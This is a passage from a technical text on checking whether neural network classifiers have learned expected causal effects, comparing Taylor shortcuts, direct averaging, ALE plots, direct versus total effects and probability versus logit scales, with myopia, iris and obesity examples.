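Using probabilities does not solve the problem. Softmax is a smooth curve, so the probabilities do have second derivatives, as Torop and colleagues note, and the correction term is no longer zero. But it reflects only the curvature of softmax and still misses the corners inside the network. If the logit for "not myopic" is always 0, the results are:

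| x₁ set to | True average logit | Shortcut's logit | True average probability | Shortcut's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.690 | 0.686 |

As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the true average probability of myopia falls by about 4 percentage points, but the shortcut shows it rising by almost 19. A sign test based on the shortcut would therefore give the wrong result.

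Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they assume smooth units, but their network for classifying iris flowers used ReLU. Jin and colleagues apply the same shortcut to their ReLU network with a softmax output. They introduce the expansion for small changes around the mean input but use it for the full spread of the children's data. Their soda curve should therefore be checked against the direct average before anyone bases an argument on it, although the example does not prove that the curve has the wrong direction. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of formula for effects that pass through other inputs, so its results need the same check wherever the network has ReLU units.

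#### Smoothing the network

Researchers who need second derivatives from a ReLU network often replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function with the formula

s(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer SoftPlus comes to ReLU. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces ReLU with SoftPlus after training, without changing the weights, to measure how inputs interact. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) does the same to measure curvature, and notes that the predictions may shift slightly while SoftPlus is in place.

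This does not fix the shortcut in the example above. With SoftPlus, |z| becomes s(z) + s(−z), and its second derivative at z = 0 is β/2. At x₁ = 0, the shortcut therefore gives (2 log 2)/β + β/4. Increasing β makes the smoothed network match the real one more closely but makes this estimate worse. The estimate is 2.64 when β is 10 and about 25 when β is 100, while the true average stays very close to 1.

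Torop and colleagues object to SoftPlus for a different reason. It smooths every unit separately, which gives little control over the result. They instead smooth the output of the whole network by averaging it over small random disturbances of the input. They then estimate the Hessian from the network's gradients at the disturbed inputs. In one test, a network had memorised a function with a different second derivative in each of four quadrants (5, 3, 12 and −10). At the point where the quadrants meet, their estimate stayed close to the average of 2.5 for all but the smallest amounts of smoothing, while SoftPlus came near that average only for a limited range of β. Their method is a better way to measure how inputs interact around a point. It offers little for estimating an average effect, because it already requires many runs of the network, and the tester could use those runs on the recorded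 cases.

### Working from a log of inputs and outputs

The Taylor shortcut requires the network's derivatives, and the direct method requires permission to run the network on altered cases. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) proposes a method that requires only a record of past inputs and the network's outputs. The method analyzes this record as a medical researcher would analyze patient data, treating each input in turn as the treatment and the network's output as the patient's health.

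The analysis has three steps:

1. Give each case a weight, chosen so that in the weighted data the treatment is unrelated to the other inputs.
2. Fit the output as a function of the treatment in the weighted data.
3. Test whether the estimated effect differs from zero at the 5% significance level, and set it to zero if it does not.

Khademi and Honavar try six ways of choosing the weights. One of them, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to cases whose treatment value is unusual given their other inputs.

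Khademi and Honavar tested the method on 1,000 artificial cases with twelve inputs. The first three inputs were close to +1 in the half of the cases with class 1, and close to −1 in the half with class 0. The other nine were noise. The first three inputs had significant effects in all six versions (p < 0.01), and they conclude that the method recovered exactly the three real effects.

Their results do not quite support this. The twelfth input is pure noise, yet in four of the six versions it has an estimated effect of −0.19 with p = 0.04, which is significant at the level they chose. Such a false alarm is unsurprising, because if nine irrelevant inputs each have a 5% chance of one and the tests are independent, at least one will occur 37% of the time. A tester who examines many inputs should use a stricter threshold for each.

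The significant effect of the third input is open to more serious doubt. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found that their network, trained on artificial data of the same design, ignored this input. Khademi and Honavar write that they used that network, but they describe it as having three layers, whereas the earlier paper used a recurrent network for this task, so it may not be the same one. If it is, the significant effect is an error. The method would be especially prone to such an error here, because the first three inputs are always near +1 together or near −1 together. Weighting the data cannot show what the network does when the third input is near +1 and the first two are near −1, because the data contain no such cases, but an experimenter can create one and run the network on it.

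Another weakness appeared on real data, where the six versions sometimes disagreed even on the sign of an effect. Khademi and Honavar analysed a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 measurements of the patient's voice. All six versions agreed that a higher age raises the predicted severity, with estimates between 15.2 and 16.8. But for one measure of unsteadiness in the voice's pitch, one version gave an effect of about −2,700 and another gave about +23,800, both with p < 0.01. Khademi and Honavar acknowledge these disagreements and advise trusting an effect only where the versions largely agree.

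The method is worth using when the tester has only a log, for instance when a company will not let outsiders run its model. A tester who can run the model can use the direct method to estimate the same effect without weights or any knowledge of the model's internal structure.

### Uncertainty bands

A curve from the direct method is exact for the network and cases used to compute it. It is uncertain only when the tester generalises from these children to other children, or from this network to others trained in the same way, and each kind of generalisation needs its own uncertainty band.

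For one fixed network, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, treat the height of the curve at a value a as an ordinary average of n outputs. Its standard error is

SE(a) = √[ Σ_j (output of case j at a − average output at a)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

A 95% band extends about 1.96 standard errors above and below the estimated curve when n is in the thousands. The 95% applies to each grid value separately, so the chance that the true curve leaves the band somewhere along the range is higher than 5%.

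This band can make a curve's direction look much less certain than it is. Suppose raising soda from level 1 to level 5 moves the output from 0.05 to 0.06 for half of the 2,748 children and from 0.95 to 0.96 for the rest. The output rises by one percentage point for every child, so the direction is certain. But the outputs at each level vary so widely between children that the band extends about 1.7 percentage points on either side of the average, and the bands at the two levels overlap.

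A tester interested in direction should therefore calculate each child's change first, then take the average and standard error of those changes. Heiß and colleagues give the general result that, once each case's curve has its own average subtracted, the sampling error depends only on how much the input's effect differs between cases, and is zero if the effect is the same in every case. The tester can then compare the interval for the average change with the smallest change that counts, such as the three percentage points set for soda. With thousands of cases, even a change of a tenth of a point may be statistically significant, so significance alone is a poor reason to call a prior confirmed or contradicted.

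To include the uncertainty from training, the tester has to train the network again several times. The steps, following Molnar and colleagues, are:

1. Draw a random part of the data, train a new network on it, and calculate the curve on the cases left out.
2. Repeat this about 15 times.
3. Average the m curves, and calculate the variance s² between them at each grid value.
4. Use √[(1/m + c) × s²] as the standard error, where c is the number of cases left out divided by the number used for training.
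5. Multiply by the critical value of the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is about 2.14 for a 95% band from 15 networks.

The correction c is needed because the networks share much of their training data, which makes their curves more alike than curves from entirely new data would be. If each network trains on 63.2% of the cases, c is 0.58 and the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

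Molnar and colleagues tested this in simulations with linear models, decision trees and random forests. Without the correction, bands that should have contained the expected curve 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time. With it, they did so 80% to 98% of the time. Drawing the training cases with replacement usually brought this rate closer to 95% than drawing them without replacement. Using more than about 20 models narrowed the bands very little and made them less reliable, since training more models on the same data adds no information about new data.

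Retraining is often the larger source of uncertainty. In one of Heiß and colleagues' simulations, with an overfitted model and 1,250 training cases, the curve for one input had a variance of 0.086, and the sampling of cases accounted for only 0.003 of that. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) finds the same pattern in a model that predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. The uncertainty band is much wider when it includes the variation from retraining, especially at very low and very high Portuguese grades.

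A clinic that plans to use one particular network needs the fixed-network band, because that network will make the predictions. A researcher who wants to know whether the Anyang data lead networks to learn a falling soda curve needs the wider band. Neither band accounts for a bias that all the networks share. If uneven data push every retrained network towards the same wrong sign, the curves will agree closely and the band will be narrow despite the error.

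## When inputs influence one another

The direct method changes one input and leaves the others as recorded. In a real child, a change in that input might also have changed some of the others. A tester who overlooks this can wrongly reject a network that has learned the right effect.

### How the sign can flip

Suppose a network gives each child a risk score of

score = 2 × eye length − 0.5 × height

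where both inputs are in standard deviations, and each extra unit of height lengthens the eye by 0.4 units. (The numbers are invented.) If the tester raises height by one unit and leaves eye length alone, the score falls by 0.5. This is the direct effect of height. If eye length changes along with height, it adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the score rises by 0.3. This is the total effect.

An eye doctor who believes that growing taller raises the risk of myopia will expect the score to rise with height. The total effect in the network matches this belief, but the direct method produces a falling line, so the doctor may wrongly conclude that the network has the effect backwards. The −0.5 means only that, among children with equally long eyes, the taller ones get lower scores, and the doctor has probably never formed an opinion about that comparison.

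Something similar may have happened when Kancheti and colleagues trained a network on data about real cars to predict whether a car's mileage was better than average. The inputs included weight, horsepower and displacement (the volume of the engine's cylinders), and they expected each of these to lower mileage. After ordinary training, the curves for weight and horsepower closely followed the expected ones, but the curve for displacement had a correlation of −0.945 with the expected one. They treat this mismatch as an error to correct through training. But most people know only that cars with bigger engines use more fuel, and those cars also tend to be heavier and more powerful. The displacement curve holds weight and horsepower fixed, so it need not contradict that knowledge.

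### Direct and total effects defined

Let T be the tested input, Z its mediators among the other inputs, and W the remaining inputs. Let t be the new value of T and t\* a baseline value. Z_t stands for the values the mediators would take if someone set T to t. Kancheti and colleagues define three effects on the network's output f:

- **Controlled direct effect:** f(t, z, w) − f(t\*, z, w), with the other inputs at chosen values z and w. Averaged over the recorded cases, it is E[f(t, Z, W)] − E[f(t\*, Z, W)].
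- **Natural direct effect:** E[f(t, Z_t\*, W)] − E[f(t\*, Z_t\*, W)]. Each mediator stays at the value it would have under the baseline.
- **Total effect:** E[f(t, Z_t, W)] − E[f(t\*, Z_t\*, W)]. The mediators respond to the change in T.

The averaged controlled direct effect is the curve from the direct method, measured relative to its value at t\*. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* adds an indirect effect, E[f(t\*, Z_t, W)] − E[f(t\*, Z_t\*, W)], in which T stays at t\* but the mediators take the values they would have if T were changed to t.

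In the height example both direct effects are −0.5, because height and eye length make separate contributions to the score. They can differ when one input's effect depends on another. Imagine a network that predicts one unit of weight loss for people who both take a drug and exercise, and none for anyone else. Half the people in the data take the drug. The drug makes everyone who takes it exercise, and nobody else exercises. The effects of taking the drug are then:

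| Effect | Exercise in the calculation | Change in predicted weight loss |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct, averaged | As recorded, so half the people exercise | 0.5 |
| Natural direct | As it would be without the drug, so nobody exercises | 0 |
| Indirect | Everyone exercises, but nobody takes the drug | 0 |
| Total | Changes from nobody to everybody | 1 |

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and Rathore (2025), in *Causal Explanations in Deep Learning Systems*, says that this holds by construction. But in the table, the natural direct and indirect effects sum to 0 while the total effect is 1. The sum is correct when the input and its mediators contribute separately, as height and eye length do, but in general the tester should calculate the total effect itself instead of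 adding the other two.

The two direct effects can also differ in a trained network. Kancheti and colleagues simulated vineyard data in which potassium influences grape yield only through other inputs, so both of its direct effects should be zero. A network with ordinary training had a typical error of 0.216 for the controlled direct effect and 0.043 for the natural direct effect.

### Which effects need a causal graph

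A tester can measure the controlled direct effect without knowing how the inputs influence one another, because the calculation fixes every input's value. Measuring the natural direct and total effects requires at least the part of the causal graph that shows which inputs are mediators, plus equations for how those mediators respond. In eight of their twelve data sets, Kancheti and colleagues did not know the graph and could calculate only the controlled direct effect.

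Data alone often cannot determine the graph. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) gives three graphs that imply the same pattern of dependence: X₁ → X₂ → X₃, X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ and X₁ ← X₂ → X₃. An algorithm that uses only this pattern cannot tell which graph is correct, even though changing X₂ would have different effects under each.

The height example has the same problem. The link of 0.4 between height and eye length could arise because height affects eye length, because eye length affects height, or because general growth affects both. The total effect of height is +0.3 in the first case and −0.5 in the other two, where intervening on a child's height would not change the eye. General growth seems the most realistic explanation. The doctor's observation that taller children are more often myopic fits all three explanations, so it supports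 a positive total effect only if height lengthens the eye.

When the graph is known, the tester can calculate a total effect as follows:

1. List the inputs that the tested input changes, starting with those it changes directly.
2. Estimate an equation for each of these mediators.
3. For each case and each grid value, set the tested input and recalculate the mediators, keeping the case's own deviation from each equation. A child whose eyes are half a unit longer than height predicts should stay half a unit above the prediction.
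4. Run the network on the changed cases and average the outputs.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* instead builds these equations into the network. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so by itself it contains only direct effects. The proposed design adds connections that follow the known causal graph. Training alternates between adjusting the ordinary layers and adjusting the whole network with a penalty when the calculated inputs differ from the recorded ones. Because this produces a new network, the method can't be used to test one that a clinic already uses.

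With either approach, the total effect depends on both the network and how the inputs affect one another in the world. The 2 and the −0.5 come from the network, while the 0.4 is a claim about children. If a total effect has an unexpected sign, the tester should check the equations for the mediators before concluding that the network is wrong.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists call confusing these effects the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table in a medical paper often lists the adjusted effects of several variables from one regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains why readers should not interpret all the numbers in that table in the same way.

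Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age influences smoking, age and smoking both influence the chance of HIV infection, and all three influence stroke. The researchers fit the model

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Nothing else in the model lies on a path from HIV to stroke, so β₁ is the total effect of HIV. β₂ is the direct effect of smoking, which omits any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely. Similarly, β₃ omits the effects of age through smoking and HIV. Many readers would take all three to be total effects. Five years later, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* that such tables were still common.

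It is easy to make the same mistake with a set of curves from the direct method, one for each input, because the plots don't show whether a curve is a direct or a total effect. In the causal graph that Jin and colleagues drew for the myopia data, height affects eye length, which affects refraction, which affects no other input. The direct method's curve for refraction is therefore a total effect, while its curve for height is a direct effect that holds both eye measurements fixed.

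Westreich and Greenland advise researchers to state the type of each effect, and to fit separate models when they want several total effects. To estimate the total effect of smoking, for example, they leave HIV out of the model. In the height example, a tester could likewise retrain the network without eye length. The new network would learn a slope of about +0.3 for height, but its curve would not show how the original network responds.

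### Why nothing confounds the direct effect on the output

Unmeasured factors can also bias regression coefficients. Westreich and Greenland show that if an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke, β₂ and β₃ no longer measure the effects of smoking and age, although β₁ still measures the effect of HIV. An unmeasured factor cannot bias the direct effect of an input on a network's output in this way.

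The network's output depends only on its 16 inputs. Any effect of household income on the output that doesn't go through soda must go through the other 15 inputs, which the tester leaves unchanged while varying soda.

The argument also applies when inputs influence each other. Boys and girls may have eyes of different lengths, but the tester leaves gender at its recorded value when changing eye length, so gender can't distort the result.

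Confounding matters again for a total effect, because the tester has to estimate how the mediators respond to the input. If general growth lengthens both the body and the eye, a regression of eye length on height overstates the effect of height on eye length. Kancheti and colleagues therefore assume that no hidden factor influences both the input and its mediators. Confounding in the training data can also shape the effect the network learns, but the direct method still measures that learned effect correctly.

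### The three unit types in the myopia study

Jin and colleagues did adjust for confounding. They first used the PC algorithm to obtain a graph with 15 arrows among ten of the inputs. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of inputs, removes links by testing for statistical independence, and then works out directions for the rest. They then divided the inputs into three types, which they call units, and estimated the effects of each type differently.

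| Type | Place in the graph | Inputs | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | No arrows to or from other inputs | Soda, eggs, white meat, near work, time outdoors, pulse rate | Taylor shortcut |
| Pure | Affects other inputs and has no confounder | Height, gender, red meat, parents with glasses, two measures of corneal curvature, two of focusing ability | Linear regressions, then the Taylor shortcut |
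| Confounded | Shares causes with other variables | Eye length, refraction | Propensity weighting and tree ensembles |

**Isolated units.** The shortcut works on the network's own function, so it estimates an effect on the network's output, and it is prone to errors on ReLU networks. If an input really has no influence on the others, its direct and total effects are equal.

The label is doubtful, though, for any habit that affects myopia. Since this study defines myopia by refraction, a habit can cause myopia only by changing refraction. The refraction input is a yearly rate of change, but a habit that makes children myopic should usually change that too. The graph has no link between refraction and either soda or time outdoors, which would mean that neither affects myopia. The trials of outdoor time would then be hard to explain, so it is more likely that the algorithm missed some weak links.

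The soda curve then shows a direct effect, while the prior about soda concerns a total effect. This mismatch could have the same cause as the one in the height example.

For pure units, the regressions estimate how the inputs affect one another in the children. Jin and colleagues use the results to shift the average inputs and their covariance matrix, then apply the Taylor shortcut to the network. In the height example, this would raise average eye length by 0.4 for each unit of height and give the correct total effect of +0.3. The resulting curves therefore describe the network's output, provided the graph, the linear equations and the shortcut are good enough. The numbers reported for separate links, such as the one from eye length to refraction, describe the children rather than the network.

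**Confounded units.** For eye length and refraction, the procedure is more elaborate:

1. Divide the input into ten bands, so that moving from one band to the next counts as a treatment.
2. Use the causal graph to choose which other variables to adjust for.
3. Estimate each child's propensity score, which is the probability of receiving the treatment given those variables, and use the scores to weight the children so that treated and untreated groups are comparable.
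4. Train gradient-boosted trees and random forests to predict the outcome in each group, and combine the two kinds of model with weights of 10 to 1.
5. Compare observed outcomes with the predicted ones, and fit a final regression to the differences to estimate the effect.

Jin and colleagues do not make clear which outcome they used. They describe the results as effects on the model's outputs, but they also write of comparing predictions with "observed" outcomes. If they used the children's recorded myopia, the procedure never uses the neural network, and its results cannot support their conclusion that the network learned the known relationships. If they used the network's outputs, the procedure does test the network, but the weighting and extra models are unnecessary, because the researchers could change eye length and run the network again.

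Repeating the analysis with a network that has random weights could show whether the curve for eye length describes the network or the children. If the curve stays the same, it describes the children. The existing checks, such as replacing the treatment with a random one, test whether the estimates are stable, not whether the curve depends on the network.

Their explanation of confounding also contradicts itself, because it describes an input that the tested input influences and then calls it a confounder. Such an input is a mediator. Adjusting for refraction when testing eye length, for example, would remove the part of the total effect that passes through refraction.

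### Combinations that never occur

Changing one input alone can create cases that could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, gives the example of a model that receives both gender and pregnancy status. A method that varies pregnancy status without regard to gender will evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the myopia data, height ranges from 97 to 143 cm. Setting it to 143 cm for everyone gives the smallest children the tallest child's height but leaves their eyes as short as before.

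The network still produces an output for such a child, so the direct effect exists. However, no training data constrained that output, and the average may depend heavily on cases that will never occur in use. Kancheti and colleagues rule this out by assuming positivity, which requires every value of the tested input to be possible with every combination of the other inputs that occurs. Westreich and Greenland note that direct effects in epidemiology can also violate positivity when they involve combinations of exposures that nobody would consider in reality.

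Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. They trained neural networks with 20 hidden units on data sets with independent inputs and on data sets in which the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. With correlated inputs, the networks' partial dependence curves varied more between simulations, and the curves for individual cases differed considerably from the true lines. Linear regression did not have this problem, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, including where there are no data.

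One remedy is to set height only to values that occur among children with similar eye measurements. But if the tester then averages the outputs at each height, the averages at low heights come from children with short eyes and those at high heights from children with long ones. In the height example, the resulting curve has a slope of +0.3, even if height has no effect on the eye, because it mixes the effect of eye length into that of height. The tester can avoid this by comparing the same children at two nearby heights.

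### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, turns that comparison into a complete curve, called an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals that each contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, run the network twice, with the input at the lower and upper ends of the case's own interval. Leave the other inputs as recorded.
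3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

Before the last step, the height of the curve at x is

Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, other inputs of case i) − f(z_{k−1}, other inputs of case i)]

where the outer sum covers every interval up to the one containing x. Interval k runs from z_{k−1} to z_k and contains n_k cases, which the inner sum covers. The calculation needs two runs per case however many intervals there are, so with 50 grid points it takes one twenty-fifth as many runs as the direct method. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 such intervals for each continuous input.

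Apley tested ALE plots on small neural networks, using 200 cases in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, were almost equal. The outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. Across 50 repetitions with new data, the ALE curves were always close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, although the networks predicted the outcome about as well as the noise allowed.

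Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, list ALE among the methods affected by impossible cases, but their analysis suggests that the problem is small. They show that ALE moves a case by at most the width of one interval, which keeps it close to real data. Wide intervals can still cause problems, for instance at the ends of the range, where cases are sparse.

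ALE still shows an input's direct effect, not its total effect. In the height example, each child's eye length is the same in both runs, so its contribution cancels and the slope is −0.5. The eye doctor would therefore object to the ALE plot as much as to the original curve.

ALE and the direct method can also disagree when inputs interact. Apley considers f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat because x₂ averages zero. But if ρ is positive, x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, so raising x₁ usually raises the output where x₁ is positive and lowers it where x₁ is negative. The ALE curve is therefore U-shaped, with the formula ½ρ(x₁² − 1). (Apley's version omits the ½.) He argues that neither curve means much by itself when the interaction is this strong, and that the tester should look at both inputs together.

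An ALE curve also combines small changes in prediction from different cases. The left end of a height curve comes from short children and the right end from tall ones, so its overall rise or fall is not the change any one child would show. It is safer to test the sign of the effect within each interval.

Calculating a total effect also reduces the number of impossible cases. When the tester makes a short child tall, the child's eyes also lengthen to what is usual for a tall child.

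### Measures of importance for dependent inputs

Much of the recent work on dependent inputs measures how important an input is, so it has limited use in a sign test. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that two common families of importance measure, those that vary an input independently of the others and those that respect the correlations between inputs, often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated. Borgonovo and colleagues propose importance measures that keep the altered cases realistic, including two based on ALE. These square the differences between outputs, which removes their signs.

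Intrinsic causal contribution, which Saha and colleagues developed for neural networks in a 2025 paper, uses the causal graph more fully. Rathore, a co-author, explains in his thesis that the method divides each input into a part that comes from its causes among the other inputs and a part that is its own. The input's contribution is the share of the output's variance that comes from its own part.

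In the height example, let height vary by itself and let eye length equal 0.4 × height plus its own part. Substituting this into the score gives

score = 0.3 × height + 2 × (eye length's own part)

Height has a variance of 1. Eye length's own part has a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the score's variance is 0.09 + 3.36 = 3.45. Height's contribution is 0.09/3.45, or 2.6%, and eye length's is 97.4%. This shows how little of the score's variation begins with height. But the contribution would be the same if the coefficient of height were −0.3, so the doctor cannot use it to check whether the network has the right sign. Calculating the contribution also requires a causal model of the inputs, as calculating a total effect does.

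### Choosing the effect that matches the prior

The tester should choose the effect before running the network, using the evidence behind the prior:

1. Find out what that evidence held fixed. A trial that assigns a habit and then waits measures a total effect. A study that adjusts for a mediator aims at a direct effect with respect to that mediator.
2. Ask whether the tested input could change any of the network's other inputs. If it could not, the direct and total effects are the same, and the direct method is enough.
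3. If it could, and the prior is about a direct effect, hold the same mediators fixed as the evidence did. When the input is strongly correlated with the others, check the curve against an ALE plot.
4. If the prior is about a total effect, let the mediators respond, and repeat the calculation for every plausible strength of response.
5. If nobody can say how the mediators respond, report the direct effect but do not count it as agreeing or disagreeing with the prior.

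In the height example, the total effect is 2b − 0.5, where b is how much eye length rises per unit of height. The effect is positive whenever b is above 0.25. A tester who is confident that b lies between 0.3 and 0.5 can tell the doctor that the network's total effect has the expected sign. If b could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the tester can't determine the sign.

The prior about soda also concerns a total effect, which would have to act through refraction. The Shanghai cohort's one-eye result for refraction is a weak basis for an equation linking soda to refraction. Until there is better evidence, the soda curve falls under the last rule, and its direction should not count against the network.

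## Reading the effects class by class

A classifier has one output per class, so an experiment on one input produces one curve per class, and these curves constrain one another. With three or more classes, whether a class's curve rises can also depend on whether the tester plots probabilities or logits.

### Effects that sum to zero

For every case, the softmax probabilities of all the classes sum to one. Their averages over the cases therefore also sum to one, whatever value the tester gives the input, and so do the baselines. Subtracting the baselines from the averages gives

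Σ_k ACE_k(a) = 0

at every value a. An input can't make every class more likely, because any gain for one class is a loss for the others.

In a two-class network, the probability curve for one class is the other's curve upside down. Jin and colleagues analysed the myopia network's two outputs separately and found that raising pulse rate raised the output for "not myopic" and lowered the output for "myopic". The second result follows from the first, so together they are one piece of evidence. A tester who checks five inputs on both outputs and counts ten matches has found only five. If the signs of the network's effects were random, the probability of that perfect score would be 1 in 32, not 1 in 1,024. The second curve is still useful for finding mistakes, because if it isn't a mirror image of the first, there is a bug in the code or the tester has plotted logits instead of probabilities.

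With three classes, any two curves determine the third, so an expert who expects an input to raise both "mild" and "severe" is also predicting that it will lower "none".

### Why a single logit has no direction

Logits don't have to sum to a fixed value, so they can all rise together. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax formula by e^t, which cancels. Logits of 102 and 100 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0.

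The added amount can also vary with the inputs. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the inputs to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that two training runs can produce networks with the same predictions but very different logit slopes. An input could even raise every logit steeply by the same amount without affecting the predictions.

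*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with six toy models that have three classes and one input. In one model all three logit curves rise, in another they all fall, and in a third they oscillate. Yet all six make identical predictions, with class A becoming more likely as the input rises and the other two less likely. In one plot the logits of A and B both rise, so a reader would wrongly conclude that B becomes more likely too.

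The difference between two logits does have a meaning, because the added amount cancels:

z_A − z_B = log(p_A / p_B)

This is the logarithm of the odds of A against B.

### A three-class example

Suppose the logits of classes A, B and C are x, 2x and 0.

| x | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C | Probability A | Probability B | Probability C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
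| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

As x goes from 0 to 1, the logit of A rises from 0 to 1, but its probability falls from 0.333 to 0.245. The logit of B rises twice as fast, so the probability of B rises while those of A and C fall. Subtracting 2x from every logit gives −x for A, 0 for B and −2x for C. The predictions stay the same, but the logit of A now falls as x rises.

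The derivative of softmax, which Lerma and Lucas work out in full, gives the general rule:

slope of p_k = p_k × (slope of z_k − Σ_j p_j × slope of z_j)

A class becomes more likely when its logit rises faster than the average rate across all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. The probability of A changes at a rate of p_A × (p_C − p_B), so it rises while C is more likely than B, peaks at x = 0, and then falls.

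### Matching an expert's claim to a scale

An expert who says that x "raises the risk of A" could mean several things, and only some of them are true of the three-class network. The table shows the changes as x goes from 0 to 1.

| What the expert means | What to plot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes more common in the whole population | Probability of A | Falls by 0.089 |
| A becomes more common relative to C, the healthy group | z_A − z_C | Rises by 1, so the odds multiply by 2.72 |
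| Among people with either A or B, more have A | z_A − z_B | Falls by 1, so the odds divide by 2.72 |

The evidence behind the claim usually shows which row applies. A study that compares patients who have A with healthy people, and excludes everyone with B, supports only the second row. A cohort study that counts new cases of A among all its members supports the first row.

The choice also matters in real data. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on nearly four million US births from 2011, with one class for infants who survived and eleven for causes of death. The usual plot shows each cause of death relative to survival, and all eleven curves fall as birthweight rises from 0 to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risks did not differ more by cause.

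For each input, the researchers then added the same function to the logit curves of all the classes, chosen so that every curve rises and falls with the average log-probability of its class. On the new plots, the risk of sudden unexpected death is only slightly higher at low birthweights, the risk of death from congenital malformations peaks at 1.5 kilograms, and the risk of a fatal accident is lower for the smallest babies. The last result is probably because the smallest babies die much more often from complications of premature birth, so fewer live long enough to have an accident. Their accident risk relative to survival is still higher. This correction works only for models that add up a separate curve for each input, but a tester who uses the direct method can average the probabilities instead.

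With two classes, a given child's probability and log odds of myopia always move in the same direction, but the size of the change depends on the scale. Multiplying the odds by 1.37, the odds ratio for frequent soda drinkers in Shanghai, takes a child from 50% to 57.8%, but takes a child at 99% only to 99.3%. If refraction alone puts most children near 0% or 100%, the network could apply the full odds ratio to every child and the average probability would still move by less than the minimum of three percentage points. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but make an exception for methods that fail when slopes get close to zero.

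Averages over several children can move in opposite directions on the log-odds and probability scales. Suppose that raising an input takes one child's log odds from 5 to 8 and another's from 1 to −1. The average log odds rise from 3 to 3.5. The first child's probability hardly changes, but the second's drops from 0.73 to 0.27, so the average probability falls from 0.86 to 0.63. The tester should therefore specify the scale in the written prior, along with the class.

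### Three early applications

In 2019, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined average causal effect (ACE) curves for each class in a network trained on a standard data set of 150 iris flowers from three species. Small petals had a positive ACE for *setosa*, medium petals for *versicolor* and large petals for *virginica*. Because the *versicolor* output is highest at medium sizes, a prior that it only rises or only falls with petal size would be wrong over part of the range. The researchers also trained a decision tree, which separated the species mainly by petal width. The network's ACE for each species was strongly positive over the range of widths where the tree predicted that species.

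The trend was reversed for sepal width, with wide sepals favouring *setosa* and narrow ones favouring *virginica*. This matches the data for those two species, whose sepals average 3.43 and 2.97 centimetres wide. The order of all three species is not fully reversed, because *versicolor* has the narrowest sepals, at 2.77 centimetres.

The experiment shows that the curves can recover patterns in the data. It doesn't compare a learned effect with an effect in the world, because trimming a flower's petals does not change its species.

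**Obesity.** *Interpretable instance disease prediction based on causal feature selection and effect analysis* (Chen, Zhang and Qin, 2022) applies a modified version of the Taylor shortcut to medical data. The first data set has 2,111 records on eating habits and weight from Mexico, Peru and Colombia. Software generated 77% of them, so about 490 came from real people. The researchers grouped the obesity levels into two classes, "normal" and "abnormal". Low weight had a positive effect on "normal" and a negative one on "abnormal", and frequent eating between meals had the opposite effects. The researchers conclude that the model agrees with common medical knowledge.

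The agreement on weight is weak evidence, because weight is part of the definition of obesity, much as refraction defines myopia in the Anyang data. Reducing the outcome to two classes also made the prior less clear. The outcome in the original data set has seven levels, the lowest being insufficient weight. If "abnormal" includes underweight people, the output for "normal" should first rise with weight and then fall.

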